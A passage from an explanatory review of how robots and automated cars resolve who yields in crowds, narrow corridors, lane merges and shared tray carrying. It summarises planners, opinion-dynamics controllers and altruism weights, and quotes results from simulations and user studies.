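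Villacorta-Atienza, Calvo and Makarov (2015), in *Prediction-for-CompAction*, argue that people may help a humanlike robot, but that a robot they see as a mere machine should not rely on their help. In their simulations, cooperation gave the robot shorter paths and fewer accidental collisions without raising the crowd's average effort. In some situations the robot did better when it planned its path without relying on cooperation, and the researchers recommend a robot that can switch between the two approaches. However, an average can hide extra effort by the few people nearest the robot, and the simulated people cooperated because the researchers had programmed them to. The cafeteria paper does not report how far customers went out of their way or whether they minded.

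The evidence for the safety worry is clearer. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five planners among simulated pedestrians based on recordings of real ones. In one version the pedestrians reacted to the robot, and in the other they followed their recorded paths as if it weren't there.

| Planner | Collisions when people react | Collisions when they don't | Ran out of time when they don't |
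|---|---|---|---|
| SARL (learned) | 0% | 71% | 5% |
| CrowdAttn (learned) | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| ORCA (a fixed rule for sharing the avoidance) | 0% | 26% | 13% |
| HiCrowd (follows groups of people) | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Separate forecasts | 0% | 9% | 15% |

A planner can thus have no collisions only because people get out of its way. The planner with separate forecasts had the fewest collisions when people didn't react, but it ran out of time more often than any other planner and took nearly twice as long as HiCrowd on average.

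People who never react are an extreme case, since most would at least try not to walk into a robot. But Zhu and colleagues point out that people may overlook a small robot, as customers did with the cafeteria robot before it had a hat.

The evidence doesn't rule out relying on people to cooperate, but the robot has to notice in time when they don't. This was fairly easy in the cafeteria because the robot could stop from full speed in half a second, travelling about 8 centimetres if it braked steadily. With the same braking, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would need about 80 centimetres to stop, which is more than the width of many of the gaps it would be trying to use.

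### Whether robots still freeze

Standard planners still freeze in crowds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) put a simulated robot in a 3-metre square with 11 to 21 pedestrians, or up to 2.33 per square metre. ORCA, a standard planner that assumes everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions, froze more as the crowd grew, even though it received the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian. Assuming cooperation therefore does not prevent freezing when the planner still finds no safe speed and direction.

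Their own planner, which learned by trial and error with 11 to 16 pedestrians, spent less than 1% of the time frozen at every density. During training, it lost points for getting too close to people, but the penalty weakened as more people gathered around it. In the densest crowd, it reached its goal with no collisions in 86% of runs, compared with 80% without that adjustment. The robot almost always reached its goal, so most of the other 14% of runs involved at least one collision, which would be far too many among real people even if the robot never stopped.

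HiCrowd instead follows people who are already going in roughly the right direction. One program, also trained by trial and error, picks a point for the robot to follow, and a second steers towards it while keeping clear of people nearby. In one simulated test with two streams of pedestrians walking in opposite directions, ORCA and the planner with separate forecasts both took the direct route into the oncoming stream and got stuck. HiCrowd took a detour with the other stream and arrived first. Following lets the robot defer to people and keep moving, but it only works when somebody is going the same way.

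Zhu and colleagues also ran 20 trials in a crowded science museum on a holiday, often with around 10 people near the robot, and saw no collisions or freezing. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%. For safety, the robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have been making room for the supervisor.

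## Two agents in a corridor: why similar planners get stuck

When two agents meet inside a passage wide enough for only one, each blocks the other's only route to its goal, so one of them has to back out. A program that only avoids collisions gives neither agent a reason to do this, because reversing takes an agent away from its goal.

Sun, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Multi-agent Interaction Generation with Imagined Potential Games*, simulated 20 encounters in a hallway of this kind. In one version, an agent that couldn't find a safe plan kept following its previous one, which led to five collisions and two deadlocks. In another, it braked instead, which prevented every collision but led to eight deadlocks, so 12 pairs got through instead of 13.

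A cleverer planner doesn't necessarily help if both agents use it. *Two-Robot Computational Landscape* (2025) proves that two idealised robots running the same program from mirrored positions will stay mirrored forever if they look, compute and move at the same moments. Each sees the mirror image of what the other sees, so it chooses the mirror image of the other's move. In a hallway, such a pair could both stop, or both back out and then both come in again. Real robots are never perfect mirror images, but the differences between them may be too small to change what their planners choose.

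### Imagined Potential Games

The program in *Imagined Potential Games*, by Sun and colleagues, lets each agent consider plans in which the other one backs out. At every step, an agent's cost is the sum of four terms, given here with their default weights:

- 0.01 times the square of its distance from its goal
- the squares of its acceleration and its turning rate
- 40 times the square of the shortfall, if it is closer to another agent than its safety distance
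- 10 times its speed, if it is reversing

Both agents in a pair incur the same penalty for being too close, so the program can add up everyone's costs, counting each pair's penalty once, and look for the set of plans with the lowest total. That set is a Nash equilibrium because, if one agent changes its plan, its own cost and the total change by the same amount. Games with this property are called potential games, and solving one optimisation problem gives every agent a plan.

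The game is "imagined" because the agents don't communicate. Each agent solves its own copy of the game. The simulation gives it the others' goals, and it assumes that they have the same safety distance and weights as it does. Like the joint planner in the cafeteria, it then carries out only the first step of its own part, which here lasts a tenth of a second, before solving the game again, so it can correct a wrong prediction quickly.

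This is enough to produce familiar behaviour. At a T-junction where walls block the view, one simulated agent drove in, met another coming through, and backed up to let it pass, although nobody had programmed that manoeuvre. A central planner that could see both agents would have kept the first one waiting at its starting point.

Sun and colleagues compared their agents with ORCA, the standard collision-avoidance method that also froze in crowds. They ran each method 20 times per setting, with random starting points and goals.

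| | Imagined games, hallway | ORCA, hallway | Imagined games, T-junction | ORCA, T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached their goals | 20 | 14 | 19 | 11 |
| Collided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 0 | 6 | 1 | 9 |

ORCA kept the agents safe but often didn't get them through. Gaps this large would rarely arise by chance (p is about 0.02 for the hallway and 0.01 for the junction), although 20 runs are too few to estimate the success rates precisely. In the 2023 hallway test, an earlier version of the imagined games also got all 20 pairs through. Those pairs took on average only 0.4 seconds longer than under a central planner, while the successful pairs in the two simpler versions took over 2 seconds longer.

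Part of the success comes from how the program searches for a plan. Its solver improves an initial guess step by step, and from a single guess it can keep arriving at the same unworkable plan. The full program tries several guesses, including random ones that favour speeding up, slowing down or turning. It succeeded in all 100 simulated hallway encounters between three agents. With a single guess, it succeeded in 29 and the other 71 ended in collisions, so an agent that plans for cooperation can still crash if it doesn't find the cooperative plan in time.

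### When each agent predicts that the other will move

A hallway encounter usually has at least two good joint plans, one in which A goes first and one in which B does. Each agent solves its own copy of the game separately, so nothing ensures that they choose the same plan. If A plans for B to go first and B plans for A to go first, both wait. Each agent responds sensibly to the move it predicts, but its prediction is wrong.

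Replanning often resolves a deadlock. In the 2023 paper, two agents were stuck 3.2 seconds into one run because one had predicted the other wrongly, but their predictions then converged. Differences between the agents also help, so the simulation gives each a random safety distance. Deadlocks are still common when walls block the view, for instance when only one of the two agents can see a third.

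The safety penalty can also keep agents from moving. Suppose an agent is 10 metres from its goal and already half a metre inside its safety distance. With the default weights, moving 10 centimetres closer to both its goal and the other agent lowers its goal cost by about 0.02 per step but raises its safety cost by 4.4, so the agent is better off standing still. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by shrinking the safety distance when traffic is slow, much as drivers accept smaller gaps when parking.

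When a deadlock still occurs, the simulator picks one agent at random and changes how it plans in one of two ways. It can increase the agent's safety distance, which makes the agent more cautious and more likely to make room. Or it can make the agent assume that the other will yield, by setting the other's goal in the agent's imagined game to the other's current position. If the other starts moving, the agent restores the other's original goal.

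Two real robots have no simulator to pick one of them, so both may apply the same remedy. If both increase their safety distance, both make room and the wait continues. If both assume that the other will yield, both set off, see each other move, restore the original goals and may end up waiting again. The paper acknowledges that independent agents can reach another deadlock this way, and it does not guarantee that they will get out.

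Coin tosses could replace the simulator. If each stuck agent tossed its own coin to decide whether to apply the remedy, exactly one would apply it half the time, and only about 3% of pairs would still be stuck after five rounds. This would work without communication, provided both agents notice the deadlock and start each round at about the same time.

Agents that keep moving can have the same problem. Winfield described an example on Robohub, in which two robots oscillated in a "dance" instead of passing each other normally. In most of his group's earlier experiments, only one robot had an internal simulation of its next moves. The dance appeared once both had one, probably because each robot's choice to dodge made the other's prediction out of date. Winfield thinks small random differences in the robots' initial directions almost certainly determine whether a pair dances or passes normally.

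### Committing to one side

Where there is room to pass, a robot can avoid the dance by committing to a side early. The controller in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* represents the robot's preference by a number z, which the paper calls its opinion. Positive values mean left, negative values mean right, and zero means straight ahead. The opinion changes over time according to:

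dz/dt = −d × z + u × tanh(α × z + γ × h + b)

The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero at a rate set by d. In the second term, the tanh function keeps any input between −1 and 1. Inside it, α × z reinforces the robot's existing preference, h measures how far the person is heading to one side of the robot, γ sets the weight given to h, and b is any built-in bias. The multiplier u is the robot's "attention", which rises as a person approaches. A second equation steers the robot away from the direct line to its goal by an angle of up to β, depending on the strength of the opinion.

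The hardest case is a person walking straight at an unbiased robot, so that h and b are both zero. When z is small, tanh(α × z) is roughly α × z, and the equation reduces to:

dz/dt ≈ (α × u − d) × z

If u is below d/α, any small preference for one side fades and the robot keeps going straight. If u is above d/α, even the smallest preference grows until the robot is firmly committed to left or right. A stray measurement or a slight difference in starting position can determine which, so the robot can commit to a side even when neither is better.

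The guarantee requires attention to rise above d/α and a tiny disturbance, which any real sensor will supply, to move the opinion off exactly zero. It doesn't require the person to cooperate or even notice the robot. Deadlock in this paper means indecision, during which the robot keeps driving at the person instead of stopping. "Deadlock-free navigation" therefore means only that the robot will choose a side. The proof doesn't show that it will turn sharply or early enough. *AVOCADO* (2024) points out that left-or-right controllers of this kind don't guarantee collision avoidance.

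They also don't help in a passage wide enough for only one. *Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation* (Cathcart, Santos and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that its robot can't stop to let a person go first, because it moves at constant speed, and that it could get stuck among obstacles.

The researchers ran 90 head-on trials in an open space 8 metres square. The robot was unbiased or biased to the left or right, and the person was told to walk straight, bear left or bear right. Each of the nine combinations had five trials with β at 30 degrees and five at 45. When the robot was unbiased and the person walked straight at it, it always chose a side, going left about as often as right. When its bias conflicted with the person's direction, it started on its preferred side and then switched.

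The larger angle made the robot's path at least 4% longer on average but generally left more space between it and the person. The robot passed closest when the person ignored it, because it then had to do all the avoiding. In separate trials with two people walking side by side, the robot went around them when they were close together and between them when they were further apart.

These trials tested the robot's steering more than its switch from indecision to commitment. With the published settings, attention reaches the critical level when a person is about 9.4 metres away, but the robot and the person started only 6.1 metres apart, so the robot would have passed that level within a tenth of a second. The earlier paper also reports only one participant, and a motion-capture system gave the robot that person's exact position. Neither paper compares the controller with another one.

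A strong commitment can be hard to reverse. In a simulation in *Spiking Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics (S-NOD) for Agile Decision-Making* (2024), a person turned sharply, the original controller changed its opinion too slowly, and the robot came within 0.3 metres of the person, which counted as a collision. A modified controller, which keeps returning to a state where small cues can change its opinion, kept the robot at least 0.96 metres away. This was a single illustrative run, but it shows the risk of committing before the other party has.

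### Agreeing on who goes first

In a narrow passage, robots need to decide who goes first. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (Alghamdi and Park, 2025) applies the same kind of equation to this choice. Each robot has an opinion about every possible order of passage. It computes the paths that all the robots would take under each order, compares them with the paths it has just observed, and increases its support for the orders that fit best. The robots can therefore agree without sending messages. When two robots begin with equally strong and opposite preferences, each goes first in about half the runs.

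The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 2 for two robots to 120 for five. Alghamdi and Park limit the work by having each robot consider only the few others most likely to get in its way. They claim only that their method makes deadlock less likely.

*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) has one robot slow down instead, while both stay on their paths. The program measures the angle between the line joining the two robots and the direction of their relative motion. A small angle means they are on course to meet. When it is below 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), the program changes a robot's speed so that one moves at least twice as fast as the other.

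In simulation, two flying robots 20 centimetres across started at equal distances from a 30-centimetre gap. The first reached its goal in 9.1 seconds and the second in 11.7. All 50 runs at the gap succeeded, as did all 50 at an intersection. Without the slowdown rule, the robots collided every time. But every method either succeeded in all 50 runs of a scenario or failed in all 50, which suggests that the runs within each scenario differed very little and that the 100 runs are closer to two test cases than to 100.

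ORCA collided in all of these runs but never in Sun and colleagues' tests. Chen and Chandra had built ORCA's avoidance rule into their own control program, so the difference is probably due more to the two implementations than to ORCA itself.

The proof that there is always a single best speed change requires the robots' speeds to differ, even if only slightly. If the speeds are identical, slowing either robot works equally well, and the original tie returns. The simulated robots also update in turn, 0.02 seconds apart, so the second can react to what the first has just done. Slowing down works because both robots approach the gap from outside. If they were already face to face in a corridor, changing speed would not get them past each other unless one of them reversed.

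Other recent methods let a separate program decide. In *Virtual Traffic Lights for Multi-Robot Navigation* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), robots plan their own paths but must send them to a central computer. When paths conflict, the computer lets one robot proceed and stops the others outside the contested area so that they don't block it. The team tried this with two four-legged robots and, separately, with small wheeled ones.

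A central program can also step in only when needed, like the one that cleared the jammed doorway in *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*. This approach still requires detecting the deadlock, and the paper leaves better detection to future work. In *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025), each robot detects deadlock itself, using an indicator that switches its deadlock resolution on and off.

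### What each method needs from the other agent

In their survey of tight-space navigation, Chandra and colleagues complain that papers in the field make different assumptions about communication and cooperation, and sometimes don't state them. These assumptions matter a great deal when one of the agents is a person.

| Method | What it claims | What it assumes about the other agent |
|---|---|---|
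| Imagined games (Sun and colleagues) | High success in simulation, no guarantee | Its goal is known, and it has similar priorities |
| Left-or-right opinions (Cathcart and colleagues) | The robot will choose a side | Its position and heading are visible; it need not react |
| Opinions about order (Alghamdi and Park) | Deadlock is less likely | Its destination is known, and it follows one of the listed orders |
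| Slowing one robot (Chen and Chandra) | A suitable speed change always exists | Its speed is slightly different, and it doesn't cancel the change |
| Virtual traffic lights (Gupta and colleagues) | More robots arrive, with fewer deadlocks | It shares its path and obeys orders to stop |

A person at a doorway won't send a path to a central computer, and may also undo a robot's attempt to break the tie. If a robot halves its speed to let someone go first and that person politely halves theirs, the two speeds have the same ratio as before. To deal with this uncertainty, *AVOCADO* uses opinion dynamics to estimate how much the other agent is cooperating, if at all. A separate program then handles collision avoidance.

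Sun and colleagues also tested their agents with simulated agents that didn't plan cooperatively. One type ignored everyone, and another avoided collisions but did nothing else to help. The imagined-game agents could adapt to both, in one case by increasing their safety distance when the other agent wouldn't move. But the 2023 paper warns that agents with aggressive or fixed settings might collide or get stuck.

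They then trained an agent by trial and error at a T-junction with two imagined-game agents. The penalty for a crash was hard to set. If it was too high, an agent could learn never to enter a narrow hallway, and if it was too low, the agent might crash on purpose to avoid the mounting penalties for waiting or backing up. With a workable set of rewards, the trained agent learned both to yield and to overtake. It became more aggressive as training continued because it could rely on the other agents to give way.

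## Changing lanes with a car that serves only the other driver

Where a motorway entry is close to the next exit, joining and leaving cars have to swap lanes within a short distance. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, simulated this with two cars, one driven by a person and the other by a planning program. The cars start side by side, and each has to get into the other's lane before the road ends.

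The researchers varied how much weight the program gave the person's goal relative to its own. At one extreme, the automated car served only the person's goal. That car missed its own lane more than half the time, yet people rated it the least considerate of all.

### The selfishness factor

The program looks for the plan with the highest joint reward:

R_J = αR_R + (1 − α)R_H

R_R is the reward the automated car (R for robot) collects over the plan, and R_H is the reward the program assumes the human driver collects. The selfishness factor, α, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 only the car's goal counts, at 0 only the human driver's does, and at 0.5 both count equally.

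Both rewards follow the same rule. At each step, a car in its target lane earns between about 0.8 and 1, depending on how close it is to the middle of the lane. A car in the wrong lane earns nothing, and a collision scores −10. A car therefore earns more the sooner it changes lanes.

Each car can speed up, slow down, hold its speed, steer left or steer right. The program considers both cars' actions together, which gives 25 combinations for each second, and it looks six seconds ahead. That makes about 244 million sequences, so it explores the most promising ones first and drops any that couldn't match the best found so far. If several plans tie for best, it picks one at random. The car follows the chosen plan for a fifth of a second, and then the program plans again.

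The person's half of the plan is only a prediction. Like the cafeteria robot's planner, the program predicts that the person will adjust to the car. It also assumes that the person is maximising the same joint reward, with the same α, so when the car is fully selfish, it predicts that the person will work for the car's goal too.

### What happened on the road

Bansal and colleagues recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had a valid driving licence. Each did 18 trials, steering with a keyboard while viewing the road from above. The road was 100 or 200 metres long and α took one of six values, both chosen at random for each trial. At the starting speed of 15 metres a second, a car would cover the shorter road in less than seven seconds. The automated car used its indicator to show which lane it was aiming for. The researchers didn't tell participants that a program was driving it.

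The table shows how often each party failed to reach its lane in the 325 recorded trials.

| α | Automated car failed | Person failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the person's goal counts) | 52.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.8 | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 (only the car's goal counts) | 6.7% | 8.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 46 trials at α = 0, in which the car failed 24 times and the person 7 times, and 47 trials at α = 0.6, in which the car failed once and the person twice. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference for the car, but it might explain the difference for the person (p is about 0.09, even if every trial is treated as independent). The evidence that the selfless car also got in people's way is therefore weaker.

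The differences between the other values of α are small, but people changed lanes significantly faster with the car at 0.6 than with the fully selfish one. More surprisingly, the selfish car was no better at reaching its own lane. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to its false assumption that the person would plan for the car's goal, which probably forced it to keep changing its plan.

After each trial, people answered "no", "don't know" or "yes" when asked whether the other car had been considerate of their goals. From α = 0.2 upwards, the more selfish the car was, the less often people called it considerate. The exception was the car at α = 0, which people called considerate least often of all. Answers to a similar question about safety showed no clear trend.

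### A car with no lane of its own

At α = 0, the joint reward is R_H, the person's reward, which depends on the person's lane and on avoiding a collision. As long as the automated car keeps clear, a plan that takes it to its target lane therefore scores the same as one that leaves it where it is. The program chooses between them at random and may choose differently a fifth of a second later. In one trial that the paper plots, the car steers towards its target lane and then back again. It doesn't settle in that lane even after the person has finished and left the way free.

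People therefore saw a car that indicated towards one lane while wandering between two. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people call a driver considerate only if the driver seems rational. The questionnaire had no question about rationality, and people may instead have been unable to tell what the car would do next. Either way, they were not judging a patient car, which would make room, let the person change lanes and then change lanes itself. The car at α = 0.2, which gave the person's goal four times the weight of its own, came closest to that, and people called it considerate most often.

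A very small weight is enough to break the tie. Suppose each car gets a reward of 1 for every second it spends in its target lane, and the program can choose from three plans. The last four columns give the joint reward.

| Plan | Car's reward | Person's reward | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car changes lanes first, then the person | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.02 | 3 | 3.2 |
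| Person changes lanes first, then the car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.98 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Person changes lanes, the car never does | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3.96 | 2 | 1.6 |

At α = 0, following the person and never changing lanes have the same score. At 0.01, following scores 0.02 higher, and the program always takes the highest score, so the car lets the person go first and then changes lanes. At 0.5, the weights are equal and the tie from the doorway returns, because the score is the same whoever goes first. On the road, a small difference in speed would usually break the tie, and none of the six α values in the experiment was exactly 0.5.

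Measurement errors from real sensors could easily exceed a lead of 0.02, so a designer might prefer a fixed rule. The program could first find the plans that are best for the person, then use the car's own goal only to choose among those.

The formula and the random tie-break cause the wandering, so it would probably appear in a better simulator too. The ratings are less reliable, because the participants used a keyboard, were in no danger and could see both cars at once from above. The three-point scale, with "don't know" in the middle, also recorded little about how they felt. Most of the recruits were men, and all but one were between 21 and 40. The program also knew the person's exact position, speed and target lane, which a real car would have to estimate.

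### When both cars put the other first

A selfless car can also fail while having a perfectly clear preference, if it meets another like it. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, simulated a car that has to leave a blocked lane and another that is already driving in the lane it needs. Their weight, w below, runs in the opposite direction to α, from 0 for a selfish car to 1 for a selfless one. Each car values an outcome at:

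(1 − w) × its own reward + w × the other car's reward

Going first is worth 1 and giving way is worth 0. A car therefore prefers to go first if 1 − w is greater than w, that is, if w is below 0.5. Two cars clash if both weights are below 0.5, because both push in, or if both are above it, because both hold back. With weights drawn at random, they clash half the time. In the simulations, the cars clashed in 13 of the 25 combinations of weights.

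A follow-up paper, *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk, 2020), measured how long a similar lane change took, with a limit of 10 seconds. When the cars agreed on who would go first, it took 4.9 or 6.3 seconds on average, depending on which went first. When each tried to accommodate the other, the average was 10.0 seconds, so they effectively never finished. When both claimed priority, the average was 9.9 seconds and the cars almost always failed to complete the manoeuvre safely.

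Geary and Gouk reduced the clashes to 9 of the 25 combinations by having each car allow for the other's altruism as well as its own. That requires each car to know how altruistic the other is, which it could at best estimate for a human driver. The formula also fails if both cars are fully selfless, because each car's reward then depends entirely on the other's and the formula divides zero by zero.

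### Altruism that keeps the car's own goal

Simulations have mostly supported a balance between selfishness and altruism. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) also gives cars a mix of their own reward and everyone else's, and states that the best result for traffic lies between the two extremes. But in the traffic model of *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (2021), slightly altruistic vehicles reduce overall delay, but reaching the lowest delay requires enough purely altruistic ones.

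The two results may differ because "altruistic" can mean different things. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), a study of congestion at bottlenecks, defines the social cost of a choice as the delay it adds to the whole system. That total includes the car's own delay, so even a fully altruistic car has an incentive to reach its destination. Bansal's selfless car had no such incentive because its formula left out its own progress.

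Courtesy can also be added to the car's own goal. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) add a term to the car's objective that measures how much its behaviour makes things worse for another driver. In their simulations, the courteous car left more space when it merged in front of a person. Its own goal was still part of the objective, which therefore gave it no incentive to wander.

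The choice of weight matters most when the two drivers' interests conflict, which may not happen often. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) analysed real lane changes and classed about 4% of the situations as social dilemmas for the vehicle changing lanes, and 11% for the vehicle that had to respond. In a social dilemma, each party does best by acting selfishly, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if both cooperated. The data included only successful lane changes, so they miss cases in which a driver refused to make room.

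### People facing cars that yield

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 exposed people to more and less deferential cars. They varied how the car drove rather than the weight in its reward, so they test Bansal's pattern only indirectly.

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 50 New York drivers a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals. In each trial, the driver and an automated car reached a junction with yield signs at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, one never did, and one responded to the driver, using a model trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers.

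Drivers found the responsive car the least stressful and the car that never yielded the most stressful. The always-yielding car came between them on stress, but it made drivers the most hesitant, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It slowed early and then crept towards the junction at a constant speed, and drivers couldn't tell whether it would stop. One called it "pushy aggressive". So even a car that has a goal can be hard to read if its yielding looks like a slow attempt to go first.

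*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, reports that the always-yielding car crossed before the person in 48 of 199 trials (24%), compared with 42% for the responsive car and 95% for the car that never yielded. In those 48 trials, people didn't take the turn the yielding car offered, but this didn't lead to deadlock because the car only slowed down and never waited indefinitely. In the model fitted to trials where the yielding car crossed first at the junction with no clear right of way, the driver speeds up, brakes and waits, then speeds up again.

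Drivers seem to want an automated car to yield in some situations but not others, whereas most people may expect a robot at a door to yield. Zhou, Woodman and Su (2026) showed 103 UK drivers simulated videos of junctions and weaving traffic. The drivers preferred the automated car to go first when it had the right of way and to hold back when a human driver had it. When priority was unclear, they generally preferred a defensive car, although they accepted an assertive one in slow crossing encounters. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue against an "always-yield" policy.

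Drivers may also take advantage of a car that defers too readily. In a driving-simulator experiment, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (*Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic*, 2025) found that people were more likely to exploit conservative automated cars. Aggressive cars made people more passive when the two cars were side by side, but people's manoeuvres became riskier and left less time before a possible collision.

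## Carrying a tray to different places: negotiating who leads

Two people carrying a table have to end up in the same place, whereas a driver who loses a contest for a gap can still drive on alone. If the two carriers pull in different directions, the table barely moves. They can talk about where to go, but people also settle it through the table, by pulling a little and feeling whether the other person comes along or resists.

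Rysbek, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Proactive Robot Control for Collaborative Manipulation Using Human Intent*, built a robot that negotiates in this way. A person and a robot arm hold opposite ends of a wooden tray, which they can take to any of three places, half a metre away and 40 degrees apart. Before each trial, each party privately receives a hard goal, a soft goal or no goal. A hard goal is a place they must reach, persuading the other party if necessary. A soft goal is a preference they may give up. A party with no goal follows. The person may not talk or gesture, so the two can signal only through force.

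### How people settle it by force

The robot's rules come from experiments with pairs of people. In *Physical Action Primitives for Collaborative Decision Making in Human-Human Manipulation* (2021), four people in changing pairs carried a tray around an obstacle 112 times without speaking. They had to keep a water bottle upright on the tray. Nearly half of the trials began with pushing and pulling. In the rest, the pair went left or right at once and never changed direction, perhaps because one of them followed the other. One person usually led at any given moment, but the leader could change. In one trial, a person set off to the right, the partner resisted and pulled the tray left, and the first person went along.

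Rysbek, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation*, gave hard, soft or no goals to 24 pairs, drawn from 16 people. Pairs who knew they shared a destination settled on a direction fastest. Among the others, negotiation was short when one person had a hard goal and the partner had no conflicting goal. It took significantly longer when the two had different soft goals, or when a person with no goal had to follow someone with a soft one. So negotiation can be slow even when one partner is ready to give way and no goals conflict, probably because it is hard to tell where a person who pulls only weakly wants to go.

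The researchers left out conflicts between two hard goals because neither person could give in. This omission is unfortunate because these conflicts are the most likely to end in deadlock.

Giving way can also go wrong when both people do it. *Recognizing Intent in Collaborative Manipulation* (Rysbek, Oh and Žefran, 2023) describes two people who pull a table in opposite directions until it stops. Each then switches to the other's direction, so they push against each other instead. They may then start talking, or one of them may decide to follow.

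A robot can detect a conflict by comparing the forces at the two ends of the tray. The difference between them is called the stretching force. If two people pull apart with 6 newtons each, the forces cancel and the tray stays put, but the stretching force is 12 newtons. If both push the same way with 6 newtons each, the tray speeds up and the stretching force is zero. When two determined people wanted to take the tray to different places, the stretching force typically rose above 5 newtons.

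The stretching force reveals a disagreement but not where the partner wants to go. For that, the researchers use power, which is force multiplied by speed, and calculate it separately for each of the three places:

P_i = F_i × v_i

Here F_i is the part of a person's force that points towards place i, and v_i is the part of the tray's velocity in that direction. If someone pushes straight towards the left-hand place and the tray moves that way, the power towards the middle place is still 59% of the power towards the left-hand place (the square of the cosine of 40 degrees), while the power towards the right-hand place is only 3%. The middle place is therefore easy to confuse with its neighbours, and the programs that Rysbek and colleagues trained on the human pairs did worst on it. People also face the middle when they start, so their first push tends to point there.

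### Follow, insist or try first

The robot arm combines its own push with the force it feels from the tray:

M × acceleration + B × velocity = robot's own push + force from the tray

M acts as a mass and B as drag. When its own push is set to zero, the arm moves wherever the person takes it, like a heavy object with some friction. A higher-level program sets how hard the arm pushes and in which direction. The program relies on an intent recogniser, which uses the person's force and the tray's movement to estimate which place the person wants. Rysbek and colleagues trained the recogniser on 12 trials with two people, and it was right about 93% of the time on six more trials.

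The program has three controllers, one for each kind of assignment:

- The follower waits until the recogniser has pointed to one place for long enough, then helps to carry the tray there.
- The hard-goal controller pushes towards its own place from the start. It pushes harder while the recogniser detects a conflict and eases off once the person agrees. If the person pulls hard enough to overpower it, it aborts, and the arm slows to a stop.
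- The soft-goal controller begins in the same way, but it gives way when the stretching force passes a threshold set below the level for aborting.

The strength of the initial push varies at random from trial to trial. The hard-goal controller is more likely to draw a strong one.

In one trial that the paper plots, the robot and the person had soft goals at opposite ends of the row. After the starting beep, each pushed towards their own goal. The recogniser identified the person's goal correctly, so the robot pushed harder and the stretching force rose. The person then gave up, and the power of their push dropped sharply. The robot detected agreement, and the two carried the tray to the robot's goal. The stretching force never reached the threshold at which the robot would have given way.

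If the person had held out, the force would have crossed the threshold, and the robot would have switched to the place it thought the person wanted and pushed towards that. If the person had then pushed the same way, the two would have finished the trip together. If they had kept disagreeing for too long, the robot would have treated its guess as wrong, become a follower and started trying again to work out where the person wanted to go.

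This fallback is useful because the robot has to guess the person's goal when it is hardest to guess. In the research on human pairs, two of the recogniser's errors came from conflicts strong enough to distort the direction of the forces. People in such a conflict can feel their partner resisting but can't tell where the partner wants to go.

Two robots with the same soft-goal threshold could get stuck like the matched planners in the corridor. The stretching force is equally strong at both ends of the tray, so they would swap goals at the same moment and, after the time limit, both become followers.

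### What happened in 240 trials

Ten people each did 24 trials with the robot, after some practice.

| Robot's role | Trials | Ended as intended | What went wrong in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 20 | 16 (80%) | 3 people mixed up their goal, 1 pushed too weakly |
| Hard goal | 90 | 78 (87%) | 8 safety stops, 4 ended at the wrong place |
| Soft goal | 130 | 117 (90%) | 5 safety stops, 2 people mixed up their goal, 6 misunderstandings |

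Most failures of the follower, which looks like the least reliable of the three, were the participants' mistakes. Without those, it succeeded in 16 of 17 trials. In the remaining failure, the person pushed so weakly that the recogniser couldn't tell where they wanted to go. The only real failure of the best recogniser in the human-pair research had the same cause. A robot that follows by sensing force may therefore work better for a firm partner than for a hesitant or frail one. The soft-goal controller has a similar problem, because it won't give way to a person who can't pull hard enough to reach its threshold.

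The criterion for success also differs between the roles. When both parties had soft goals, a trial succeeded if the tray reached either one's place. With the hard-goal controller, only the robot's place counted. Those 90 trials are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many involved a real conflict. In the four that ended at the wrong place, the person may not have noticed the conflict, or the robot may have sampled a push weak enough to feel like a soft goal.

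In 60 trials where both the robot and the person had soft goals, the tray went to the robot's place 34 times and to the person's 26 times. Rysbek and colleagues take this as evidence that the robot can both take the initiative and defer. The split is close enough to even that chance could explain the difference. The robot also didn't keep switching between agreement and disagreement, averaging 0.7 switches per trial with a soft goal and 0.8 with a hard goal.

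Afterwards, people rated the robot on seven-point scales. It scored 6.2 for responsiveness, 5.8 for comfort, 5.4 for predictability, 5.3 for acceptability as a partner for longer work and 5.2 for similarity to a human. These are good scores, but each person rated all 24 trials together, so the ratings can't show whether people liked the robot better when it followed or when it insisted. There was also no other robot to compare it with.

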